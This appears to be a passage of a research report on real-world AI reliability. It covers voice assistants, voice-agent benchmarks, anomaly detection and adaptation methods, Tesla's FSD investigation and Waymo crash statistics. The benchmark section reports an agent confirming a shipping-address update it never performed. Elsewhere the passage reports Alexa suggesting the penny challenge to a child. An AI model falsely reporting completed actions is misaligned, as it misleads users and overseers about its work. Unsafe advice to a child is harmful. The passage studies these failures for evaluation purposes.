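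Reviewers also test a particular version in a particular home. The person in the year-long test spent months deleting old routines and duplicate devices before getting good results, so some earlier failures may have come from a disorganised setup. Amazon changes the models and software behind Alexa+ over time. User complaints are no more representative than reviews. TechRadar's *Definitivamente estamos probando la versión beta de esta tecnología* describes users who are happy with Alexa+, and others who say Reddit's negative tone creates the impression that it is failing.

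A tester also usually cannot tell which part failed. When the lamp request went to the heating instead, the cause could have been the transcript, the choice of tool or the names of the devices.

### Gemini for Home and the rebuilt Siri

Reviews of Gemini for Home show a similar trade-off. The tester with the broccoli question considered it a massive upgrade over Google Assistant, especially for long or unusual requests. Another tester, in Android Authority's *I just got Gemini on my Google Home and Nest speakers*, found it painfully slow. The nearest speaker answered only two or three of the 10 to 15 commands the tester gave each day. But these speakers had already had problems for months with Google Assistant, so Gemini cannot be the only cause.

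The second tester also disliked how the form of the answers varied. Google Assistant had always given the weather in the same order, but Gemini might put the temperature at the beginning or the end, so even a correct answer could be awkward to use if the listener had to wait for the important part.

Forkast reported that testers on The Vergecast, a technology podcast, also found Gemini for Home slower than its predecessor and often unable to control devices. They suspected that it still passed commands to the old Google Assistant system. If so, a request could fail because of the new model, the old software or the connection between them. By August 2026, Google's new speaker was dependable but still slow, according to *Google Home Speaker Review* (Doud, 2026).

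Apple released Siri AI with iOS 27 in September 2026, according to *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026). It was still a beta with a waiting list, so the evidence covers only a short period. Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better?* tested a pre-release version, in which Siri turned on a 7:30 alarm, listed two others set for around the same time and then turned on "those as well". This requires keeping track of the conversation, which the old Siri did poorly.

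The Techlicious tester noticed no invented answers. But when asked about the last call from one contact, Siri replied that there was no record of one, although the contact had called several times. To a user, that is also a false answer, even if it comes from a failed search. Siri has to index a user's messages, photos and other data before it can search them properly. In SlashGear's *We Tried The New Siri Beta*, this took a couple of days on one device and more than a week on another.

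After the release, the tester in TechRadar's *Siri AI vs ChatGPT* asked Siri to find theatre tickets in an email, and Siri found them only after the tester added the theatre's name. RBC-Ukraine's *Масштабний збій Siri в iOS 27*, relaying a Macworld report, describes delays on basic Apple Watch commands and dropped connections that erase the context of a conversation. Because testers gave each assistant different requests, their reports can't be used to rank Siri, Alexa+ and Gemini for Home.

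### Controlled tests with simulated callers

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled benchmark that gives every system the same 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. A language model plays the caller, and a text-to-speech model provides the voice. The agent being tested has to ask for details, follow the company's rules and change the right records. It succeeds if it gives the caller the necessary information and leaves the database in the correct state.

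The researchers tested three speech-to-speech models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, released between December 2025 and February 2026. In the clean condition, callers had American accents and did not interrupt. The realistic condition added other accents, background noise, lost sound, interruptions and callers' remarks to other people. Both conditions used telephone-quality audio.

| System | Text | Clean speech | Realistic speech |
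|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 85% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, without reasoning | 54% | – | – |
| xAI | – | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI | – | 49% | 35% |
| Google | – | 31% | 26% |

The gap between 85% and 51% doesn't measure the effect of speech alone, because GPT-5 can reason at length before replying, while a voice agent has to answer quickly. On average, the best voice model came within 3 points of GPT-4.1, which answers without that extra reasoning, but the gap varied widely between tasks. On telephone-company tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 34% and xAI's voice model 58%. To isolate the effect of speech, the researchers would need to connect a speech recogniser to GPT-5 and run the same tasks, which they did not do.

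They did test noise, accents and turn-taking separately on the 114 shopping tasks. "Turn-taking" here means interruptions, "mm-hmm", coughs and remarks to other people.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
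| All three added | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Of the three difficulties, accents reduced the average score most, mainly because xAI's score fell 18 points; Google's barely changed. Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative, not definitive, because the accented voices were synthetic. xAI also scored higher with all three difficulties (39%) than with accents alone (30%), probably partly by chance. With 114 tasks, two scores near 50% can differ by about 13 points by chance if the runs are independent. Using the same tasks in each condition reduces this margin, but differences of 2 to 4 points are still weak evidence.

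The models also made different conversational errors. OpenAI's model scored 100% for replying when it should and stopping when interrupted, but it ignored only 6% of coughs, "mm-hmm" and speech meant for somebody else. At home, responding to such sounds could cause errors like the deleted timer. xAI's model ignored 57% of them but interrupted 84 times per 100 turns.

Two reviewers examined 91 failed conversations, chosen from tasks that were easier in text or in clean speech. They traced 77 failures to the agent and the rest to the simulated caller. Among the agent's failures, 29 began with a reasoning error, 26 with a transcription error and 12 with a hallucination. In one, the agent confirmed that it had updated a shipping address without making a tool call, as in the alarm example. Better speech recognition would help, particularly with names and email addresses, but many failures would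 remain.

### Newer models and repeated attempts

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested newer speech-to-speech models on 144 scenarios. Most are calls to a bank, an insurer or a similar institution. In the others, the agent guides a pedestrian through a simulated city. The researchers ran each scenario five times per model, which shows whether an agent can repeat a success. The table gives results under realistic audio conditions. Credentials are details, such as names or account numbers, that callers use to identify themselves.

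| Model | Success in one attempt | At least one success in three | Error rate on spoken credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 49.0% | 69.4% | 14.4% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 43.3% | 65.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 39.8% | 63.9% | 15.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1-mini | 18.8% | 35.8% | 20.2% |
| Nova 2 Sonic | 1.1% | 1.9% | 33.3% |

GPT-Realtime-2.1 succeeded in 43.3% of single attempts, but when given three attempts at the same scenario, it succeeded in all three only 21.2% of the time. If every scenario were equally difficult and attempts were independent, it would have done so 8.1% of the time (0.433³). The model must therefore handle some scenarios fairly consistently and others hardly at all. A demonstration that uses only the scenarios it handles consistently would make it look far more reliable than it is.

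Although Amazon makes both Nova 2 Sonic and Alexa+, Nova 2 Sonic's score is not evidence that Alexa+ completes only 1% of requests. Amazon's account does not mention Sonic, and every model in the test used its provider's default settings. Nova 2 Sonic made too few tool calls in 58% to 95% of the institutional calls, depending on the type of institution. It also had the best score for ignoring irrelevant sounds, which is easier for a model that seldom acts. The other models usually erred by making too many tool calls.

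The top score, 49.0%, is higher than the 38% in τ-Voice, but the tasks differ, so the gap does not measure progress between model generations. Neither benchmark tests a home assistant. Changing a booking under an airline's rules takes more steps than switching on a lamp, and a wrong credential can block all of them. The simulated callers in both benchmarks are also more patient than real ones.

### Harmful advice and unwanted actions

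Older assistants gave dangerous advice too. In a 2018 study, Timothy Bickmore and colleagues asked 54 people to put medical questions to Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant and then decide what to do. Participants reached a decision in 168 of 394 tasks. In 49 of these, the action could have caused harm, and in 27 it could have been fatal. Some of the danger came from how people phrased their questions, since an answer that is accurate for the question asked can be unsafe if the user left out a medicine.

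In December 2021, a ten-year-old asked Alexa for a challenge, and it suggested plugging a phone charger partway into a socket and touching a penny to the exposed prongs. Alexa had found this "penny challenge" on the web, and Amazon changed the system after the child's mother publicised the incident. Answers retrieved from existing text can therefore be unsafe, and a language model that bases its answers on web pages carries the same risk. A generative assistant can also combine harmless sources into a dangerous instruction.

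Children may be at particular risk because the new assistants understand them better and give them longer answers. BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026* describes a children's mode that starts when Alexa+ identifies a child's voice. If Alexa+ misidentifies the voice, the child could get the adult version. Better recognition of children's speech is a benefit, but testing recognition does not show whether the answers are suitable for children.

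A model that refuses a dangerous request in text may not refuse it in speech, where an accent, background noise or an unfinished sentence can change the input. A fair test would present the same requests in both forms and include harmless requests that sound similar, so that an assistant could not get a perfect score by refusing everything. τ-Voice does not score harmful advice. DuplexWorld grades some refusals, but these occur in calls to institutions, so its results do not show how often Alexa+ or Siri would give a child or a patient dangerous instructions.

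An assistant's delays matter more in a car, which travels about 14 metres in one second at 50 kilometres per hour. Its errors are also harder to correct, because a driver cannot safely check a transcript. DuplexWorld's walking scenarios include a milder version of the delay problem, in which a pedestrian may pass a junction before the agent finishes an instruction. The best model completed 53.3% of the walking scenarios. They involve no driver or vehicle, so they cannot establish how safe an in-car assistant is.

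Asking for confirmation before an action can prevent some harm, but only if the assistant reads back what it is about to send. In the Consumer Reports test, Alexa+ gave the correct home address when asked, but the Uber order contained a wrong one. Reading the pickup and destination from the pending order would have exposed the mistake before a car arrived. Users would find it tiresome to confirm every light switch, so designers have to reserve confirmation for actions that cost money, affect other people or are hard to undo.

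## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and adapting during use

A driver often cannot tell that a car's cameras have missed something, and a user may not notice that an assistant misheard a number. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike the training data, so that the system can warn the driver, slow down or ask the user to repeat a request. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model using the unlabelled data it receives in use. Many methods of both kinds rely on the model's own confidence, which can be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

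### When confidence matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the boxes that a detector reports with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch after sorting predictions into groups of similar confidence:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

Here N is the total number of predictions, nₖ is the number in group k, accₖ is the share of that group that is correct, and confₖ is the group's average confidence.

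A low overall calibration error can hide a failure in rare conditions. Suppose a detector reports 10,000 boxes, all with 90% confidence. In clear weather, 8,645 of 9,500 boxes are correct (91%), and in fog, 355 of 500 are (71%). Overall, 9,000 boxes (90%) are correct, so the calibration error is zero even though the detector is overconfident in fog.

Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores z by a constant T:

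pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a number, T, before converting them to probabilities. With two classes and raw scores of 4 and 0, the model's confidence is 98% when T is 1 and 88% when T is 2. Developers choose T using data held out from training, so a value chosen on clear-weather data may leave the model overconfident in fog.

Speech recognisers can be very confident in transcripts that are mostly wrong. In *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, Fang, Xie and Liu (2026) added noise to audiobook recordings and selected the 100 clips on which the smallest version of Whisper was most confident. The model's word error rate was 83.61% on these clips, compared with 45.06% in the full test with that kind of noise. Loops of repeated text may account for some of this, because they raise the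 average confidence of a wrong transcript.

### Four ways to score an unfamiliar input

A detector of unfamiliar inputs gives each input a score s(x) and raises an alarm above a threshold. The simplest score uses output confidence:

s(x) = 1 − maxₖ p(k|x)

Checking output confidence takes almost no computation, but the probabilities of the known classes must add up to 1, so a horse-drawn cart can receive 95% for "lorry" because it looks even less like a car or a cyclist. Whisper's filter for silent segments also relies partly on output confidence, which is why stock phrases get past it.

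Another approach measures distance in feature space. With h for the encoder's features, μₖ for the average features of class k and C for their covariance, which describes how the features normally vary, the Mahalanobis distance gives:

s(x) = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 4 adds 16 to the score when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.64 when it is 5. The score can flag a cart that the output layer classifies confidently, if the encoder's features distinguish the cart from a lorry. It can also flag something unfamiliar but harmless, such as an unusual billboard.

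Reconstruction error uses a network trained to compress and rebuild ordinary inputs:

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

The rebuilt version x̂ should match the input poorly when the input is unfamiliar. However, simple inputs are easy to rebuild, so a nearly uniform grey image of thick fog may have a lower reconstruction error than a clear picture of a busy street.

Developers can also train M models from different starting points and measure how much they disagree:

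s(x) = H(p̄) − (1/M) · Σₘ H(pₘ)

H is entropy, which is high when a model divides its probability among several classes, and p̄ is the average of the models' probabilities. If one model gives a 100% probability that a shape is a pedestrian and another gives a 100% probability that it is a shadow, the score is 0.69. If both give each answer 50%, the score is zero because their predictions match, even though the image is ambiguous. Ensembles multiply the amount of computation needed, and they miss errors that all their models learned from the same data or teacher.

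### Why unfamiliar inputs can have a high likelihood

Some generative models assign a probability density p(x) to each input. Flagging inputs with a low density seems a natural test, but an input can have a high density without resembling anything in the training data. Take a model whose data follow a bell curve with variance 1 in each of d independent dimensions:

log p(x) = −½‖x‖² − (d/2) · log 2π

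If d is 10,000, almost every training example has a ‖x‖² close to 10,000. An input of all zeros has a log-density about 5,000 higher than those examples, even though the model would almost never generate it. If zero stands for average grey, a blank grey image has a higher density than any photograph in the training set.

Real image models are more complicated, but they can fail in a similar way. Fog makes neighbouring pixels alike and therefore easy to predict, and silence or a steady hum makes audio easy to predict. Developers can flag inputs with unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. This may still miss a strange object in an ordinary scene, because the object covers too few pixels to change the density of the whole image much.

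Self-supervised features avoid some of these problems. An encoder trained only to separate cars from lorries can discard whatever distinguishes a cart from both, whereas self-supervised training favours keeping more detail. But an encoder that learned to match sharp and blurred views of the same image may produce nearly the same features when a camera loses focus, making the fault hard to detect from those features.

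The robustness that makes broadly pretrained encoders useful for driving can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. An encoder that has processed millions of foggy images may give a foggy street similar features to a clear one, even though the planner using those features trained only in clear weather. Measuring how far an input is from the planner's own training data, and separately checking the camera's sharpness and exposure, would reduce this risk.

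Some unfamiliar situations do not affect image quality. In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested models that use a map and road users' recorded positions to predict where they will go. They held out the 15% of about 45,000 Waymo scenes with the most road users that annotators had judged irrelevant to the car's behaviour, then deleted those road users. Ideally, the deletions would not affect the predictions for the car. For each of four models, the closest of six predicted end points was 21% to 27% further from the true end point than in the validation scenes.

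The deletions do not explain the whole increase. A basic model that received neither the map nor information about other road users also had 12% more error on the held-out scenes, so those scenes must have been harder in other ways. Even so, a camera check could not have detected this shift.

### About 105 false alarms for each true one

A detector that looks accurate in a laboratory can be unusable on the road because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar frames and 1% of ordinary ones. The number of false alarms per true alarm is:

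f · (1 − b) / (d · b) = 0.01 × 0.9999 / (0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 105

Here b is the share of unfamiliar frames, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar frames, the same detector would give 95 true alarms for each false one.

At ten frames per second, this detector would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and drivers would soon ignore it. To raise only one false alarm for each true one, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0095% without detecting fewer unfamiliar inputs. Requiring three flagged frames in a row would limit false alarms to one in a million ordinary sequences only if errors were independent, but a reflection that causes a false alarm in one frame will often cause another in the next.

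The problem is less severe for fog and low sun, which are more common and last longer. If 1 frame in 100 is degraded, the same detector gives about one false alarm per true alarm.

The alarm also has to come early enough for the driver to stop. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond at 30 metres per second travels 75 metres before braking, then needs at least another 57 metres to stop on a dry road. If fog limits visibility to 100 metres, a warning triggered by an obstacle comes too late, so the system has to respond to the fog itself.

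### Tesla's degradation warnings

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software warns drivers in time when its cameras' view deteriorates. FSD controls the car under a driver's supervision and relies only on cameras to perceive the road. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It then introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise this deterioration and alert the driver.

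NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. One of them, on 28 November 2023, killed a pedestrian. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which summarises the evaluation, Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day.

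NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. By then it had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one and one that caused an injury. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002. It also includes six more recent incidents that may be related.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. These conditions included glare and airborne material such as dust. NHTSA also found other crashes in Tesla's responses in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, but NHTSA's wording leaves unclear whether this happened in all nine crashes. In those cases, both perception and the warning system failed, which is a risk whenever the two depend on the same images.

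Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it installed. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and it had concerns about both the original and the updated system.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a failure rate, because NHTSA's summaries don't include how far the cars drove in poor visibility. The count may also be too low, since Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently. Those limitations concern its crash records and are not evidence of incorrect labels in its training data. Tesla's published overall crash rates don't show how often the warning system fails in glare.

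Tesla says publicly that cameras are sufficient. During an April 2025 earnings call, it said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes an earlier post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain.

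A hypothetical example shows what is right and wrong with the argument about radar. Suppose a camera estimates the distance to a car with a typical error of 2 metres in clear weather and 20 metres in glare, while radar has an error of 5 metres in both. If the errors are independent and the software weights each sensor correctly, the combined error σ is:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Radar reduces the error only from 2 to 1.9 metres in clear weather, but from 20 to 4.9 metres in glare. If the software keeps its clear-weather weights in glare, though, the combined error is about 17 metres. Radar therefore helps most when the system detects that the camera has degraded, for example from a large disagreement between the sensors.

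NHTSA is now examining Tesla's decision to remove radar. On 2 July 2026, it sent the company a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that the request has 24 parts and seeks an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that somebody at Tesla argued for radar, but it does not show what evidence the document contains.

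*NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article by 快科技 based on Electrek's report, says the request also covers a 2024 change to the degradation alert, from red to yellow and without a sound. The change matters because a prompt alert helps little if the driver does not notice it.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA extended the deadline for some of them in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, so the investigation was still open on that date. An engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months and is the last step before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

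NHTSA has not identified a training method as the cause of the crashes. Its summaries cover cameras, alerts and software updates, not how Tesla trained its networks. Outsiders have little else to examine, because nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The crashes could have resulted from too few examples of glare in the training data, a poorly chosen alert threshold, or images that contained too little information for any network.

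### Learning from the model's own guesses

No adaptation method can restore detail that a glare-saturated camera never recorded. It can help when the information is still present but looks different from the training data. One common method, entropy minimisation, changes the model's parameters to make its outputs more decisive. For a detector that gives an object a probability q, the loss is:

H(q) = −q · log q − (1 − q) · log(1 − q)

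The loss is 0.67 when q is 0.6 and 0.06 when q is 0.99. So if the detector gives a 60% probability to a dark shape being a shadow, training pushes that probability towards 100%, even if the shape is a pedestrian. This is the same confirmation bias as before, but it occurs during use, when a developer can't check the labels. Each update starts from the parameters changed by the previous one, so small mistakes can accumulate.

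Adaptation can also stop a confidence-based alarm from working. The updates make the model more confident even when they don't make it more accurate, so the alarm's warning score falls. A monitor that relies on confidence should therefore use the outputs of an unadapted copy of the model.

Fang and colleagues measured this danger on the 100 high-confidence clips described above. SUTA, an earlier method based on entropy and confidence, raised the word error rate from 83.61% to 122.37%.

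### From Boston to Singapore

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* adds a signal from outside the perception model. The software recalculates where the planner, one frame earlier, would have expected the car to be now, and compares this position p̂ with the actual position p:

L = H + λ · ‖p̂ − p‖²

H is the average entropy of the perception outputs, and λ is 1. Adaptation changes only the values that rescale and shift the network's features, which make up about 0.01% of the parameters on average, according to the study's parameter counts. Adaptation takes about 20 milliseconds per frame.

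To limit drift, the software keeps new parameter values close to a running average of past ones and rejects any update that doesn't reduce the position error. It also restores the original parameters at the start of each scene.

The researchers tried this on the SparseDrive planner, which was trained in Boston. Its path error was 0.61 metres in Boston and roughly double that in Singapore. Its collision rate in Boston was 0.01%.

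| District | Path error before | Path error after | Collision rate before | Collision rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Adaptation reversed 10% to 36% of the increase in path error and 8% to 46% of the increase in collisions. It helped least in Holland Village, where the planner performed worst. Even in One-North, the adapted planner's path error remained almost 50% higher than in Boston.

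Across six planners, adaptation reversed an average of 36.4% of the increase in path error caused by severe simulated noise in the camera images. One planner raises that average considerably. Noise increased its error only from 0.63 to 0.65 metres, and adaptation reversed 94.8% of that increase. The average for the other five was 24.7%.

The safeguards clearly helped in some cases. For one group of frames, SparseDrive recovered 25.8% of its lost accuracy with them, but adapting without them increased the loss by 27.5%. Reducing the position error does not ensure safety, however. When the researchers adapted another planner, UniAD, on the position error alone with the safeguards on, its path improved but its collision rate rose slightly.

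These tests also give the method an advantage it would not have when controlling the car. A person drove the recorded car, so its actual position shows what a competent driver did. If the planner were in control and steered towards the kerb, the car's position would match the faulty plan. The position signal could still reveal a skid or a steering error, but not necessarily a bad decision.

The closed-loop results are encouraging but limited. All five planners tested on ten simulated routes with image noise had better driving scores after adaptation. The number of routes with a collision fell from seven to four for one planner and stayed at eight for another. Where several settings were available, the researchers reported the one with the highest score after adaptation, so the results probably overstate what a developer could expect from a setting chosen in advance.

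Adaptation also depends on accurate position measurements. In tests that combined motion blur with errors in position and heading, UniAD recovered 58% to 72% of its lost path accuracy at the three milder levels. It recovered only 4% when the typical position error was 2 metres, and none when it was 4 metres.

### Recognisers that adapt to each recording

A speech recogniser has no later position to compare with its guess, so Fang and colleagues use a second model as a judge. Their method, ASR-TRA, has five steps:

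1. Whisper transcribes the recording normally.
2. The software adds a short set of adjustable numbers, called a prompt, to the decoder's input and generates four more transcripts with some randomness.
3. CLAP, a model trained to match sounds with text, scores how well each transcript fits the recording.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring transcripts more probable.
5. Whisper transcribes the recording again, and the software restores the original parameters.

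The loss in step 4 is:

L = −Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) · log P(yᵢ | x)

Here rᵢ is CLAP's score for transcript yᵢ, and r̄ is the average score. A transcript that scores above average becomes more likely, even if Whisper originally assigned it a low probability. Restoring the parameters prevents errors from accumulating, but it also discards any adaptation to a user's accent.

The next table gives average word error rates in per cent for Whisper Tiny. SGEM is another method based on entropy.

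| Test | No adaptation | SUTA | SGEM | ASR-TRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight kinds of background noise | 32.71 | 32.27 | 30.22 | 28.64 |
| Six groups of non-native speakers | 32.11 | 32.59 | 31.40 | 28.21 |
| 100 most confident noisy clips | 83.61 | 122.37 | 63.00 | 45.17 |

ASR-TRA removed about an eighth of the errors in both the noise and accent tests. It improved results for all eight kinds of noise, whereas SUTA worsened results for three. The benefit varied more between accents. The word error rate fell from 32.74% to 22.92% for native Arabic speakers and from 61.21% to 53.84% for native Vietnamese speakers, but it rose slightly for Korean speakers.

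An external model's scores can also be wrong. CLAP's scores had a rank correlation of −0.431 with the word error rate, so higher scores tended to go with fewer errors, but the link was far from reliable. A model that scores overall meaning may also barely distinguish "turn the heating on" from "turn the heating off", and the study did not test short commands. CLAP works mainly with English.

Using a language model as a second judge lowered the error rate in one noise test from 36.65% to 35.49%, but increased processing time from about half a second per recording to more than four seconds. Even the half-second time was measured on a workstation graphics card, so processing would probably be slower on a smart speaker. The tests covered only Whisper's two smallest versions, and larger ones may improve less because they are already more robust.

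## Crash, recall and investigation records of deployed vehicles

NHTSA's count of Tesla crashes in poor visibility did not include the distance driven. Waymo publishes the distance its driverless cars cover, so outsiders can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. Waymo's recalls describe situations that its software handled wrongly, many of which never led to a crash.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

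By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
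|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing only for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction could be from about 85% to 99%.

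Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It also counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, because a crash between two human drivers puts two vehicles from the benchmark population into the records. In simplified form, the benchmark is:

B = Σ w · (c / m), summed over small areas of the map

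Here c is the number of vehicles that human drivers crashed in an area, m is the distance they drove there, and w is the share of Waymo's own miles in that area. Suppose the human rate is 6 crashed vehicles per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If Waymo drives 80% of its miles downtown, the benchmark is 5.2. If human drivers do only 20% of their driving downtown, their overall average is 2.8, and comparing Waymo with that average would make it look worse because it drives more where crashes are more common.

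The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a benchmark of 404, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. In most rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, another vehicle hits the driverless car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined the more serious rear-end crashes from several operators and found that the driverless car hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit, whereas human drivers hit and are hit equally often.

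### Who checked the figures

Waymo did this analysis itself. It has published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo also lists the federal report number of each crash, so others can repeat the count.

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024, covering 977 separate incidents. They removed incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

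Only 22% passed that test, counting those rated "maybe". They included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in almost 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, 4.06. Allowing only for chance in a count of 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo drove only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the overall human rate, drivers would have about two crashes over that distance.

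The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, since Waymo's own page reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures measure different outcomes over different periods. IIHS also used an average for the whole urban area, without weighting it towards busier districts as Waymo does, so its comparison may understate Waymo's safety. But the gap shows how much a result can depend on the benchmark.

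The IIHS study is not completely independent either. It took its mileage from Waymo and its crash descriptions from operators. Jang applied a similar test with a language model and found that these descriptions often omit relevant facts. The model classified 46% of the crashes for which the federal file named a police agency as not worth reporting, because their descriptions never mentioned the police. IIHS may have undercounted for the same reason. Even if the true number were 128 instead of 64, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than the human rate.

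### Streets, minor crashes and empty cars

Critics also question whether Waymo's driving is comparable to everyone else's. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers. Waymo partly addresses this by weighting by area, but it cannot adjust for time of day because the traffic data are annual averages. Waymo's cars had a larger share of their crashes in the dark than human drivers did. They may drive more at night or perform worse at night, but the published mileage is not enough to determine which.

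Differences in reporting could bias the result in either direction. Operators have had to report contacts that a human driver would ignore. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Waymo therefore compares injuries and airbag deployments, which are easier to match.

The comparison also raises the human injury-crash rate, on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. If it does this by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, the human rate without the correction would be 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower.

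Nearly half of Waymo's driverless miles had no passenger who could be injured. Jang found that 28% of the driverless crashes in one comparison injured someone, compared with 66% of human crashes. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the difference. These figures measure how often a crash causes an injury, not how often cars crash. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell about as much as injury crashes.

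The average human driver is also an easy standard to beat, since the average includes drunk and exhausted people in old cars. Waymo says nobody has good figures for the miles that sober, attentive people drive. Newer cars are easier to compare separately. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars, and 86% and 90% fewer than the newest ones. The age of human-driven cars therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage.

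These findings do not generalize to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was below the human benchmark, but the rate for Cruise, a rival that has since closed, was well above it.

### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet must drive without a failure to show that its failure rate is below a given value:

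n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is lower. Measuring their rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

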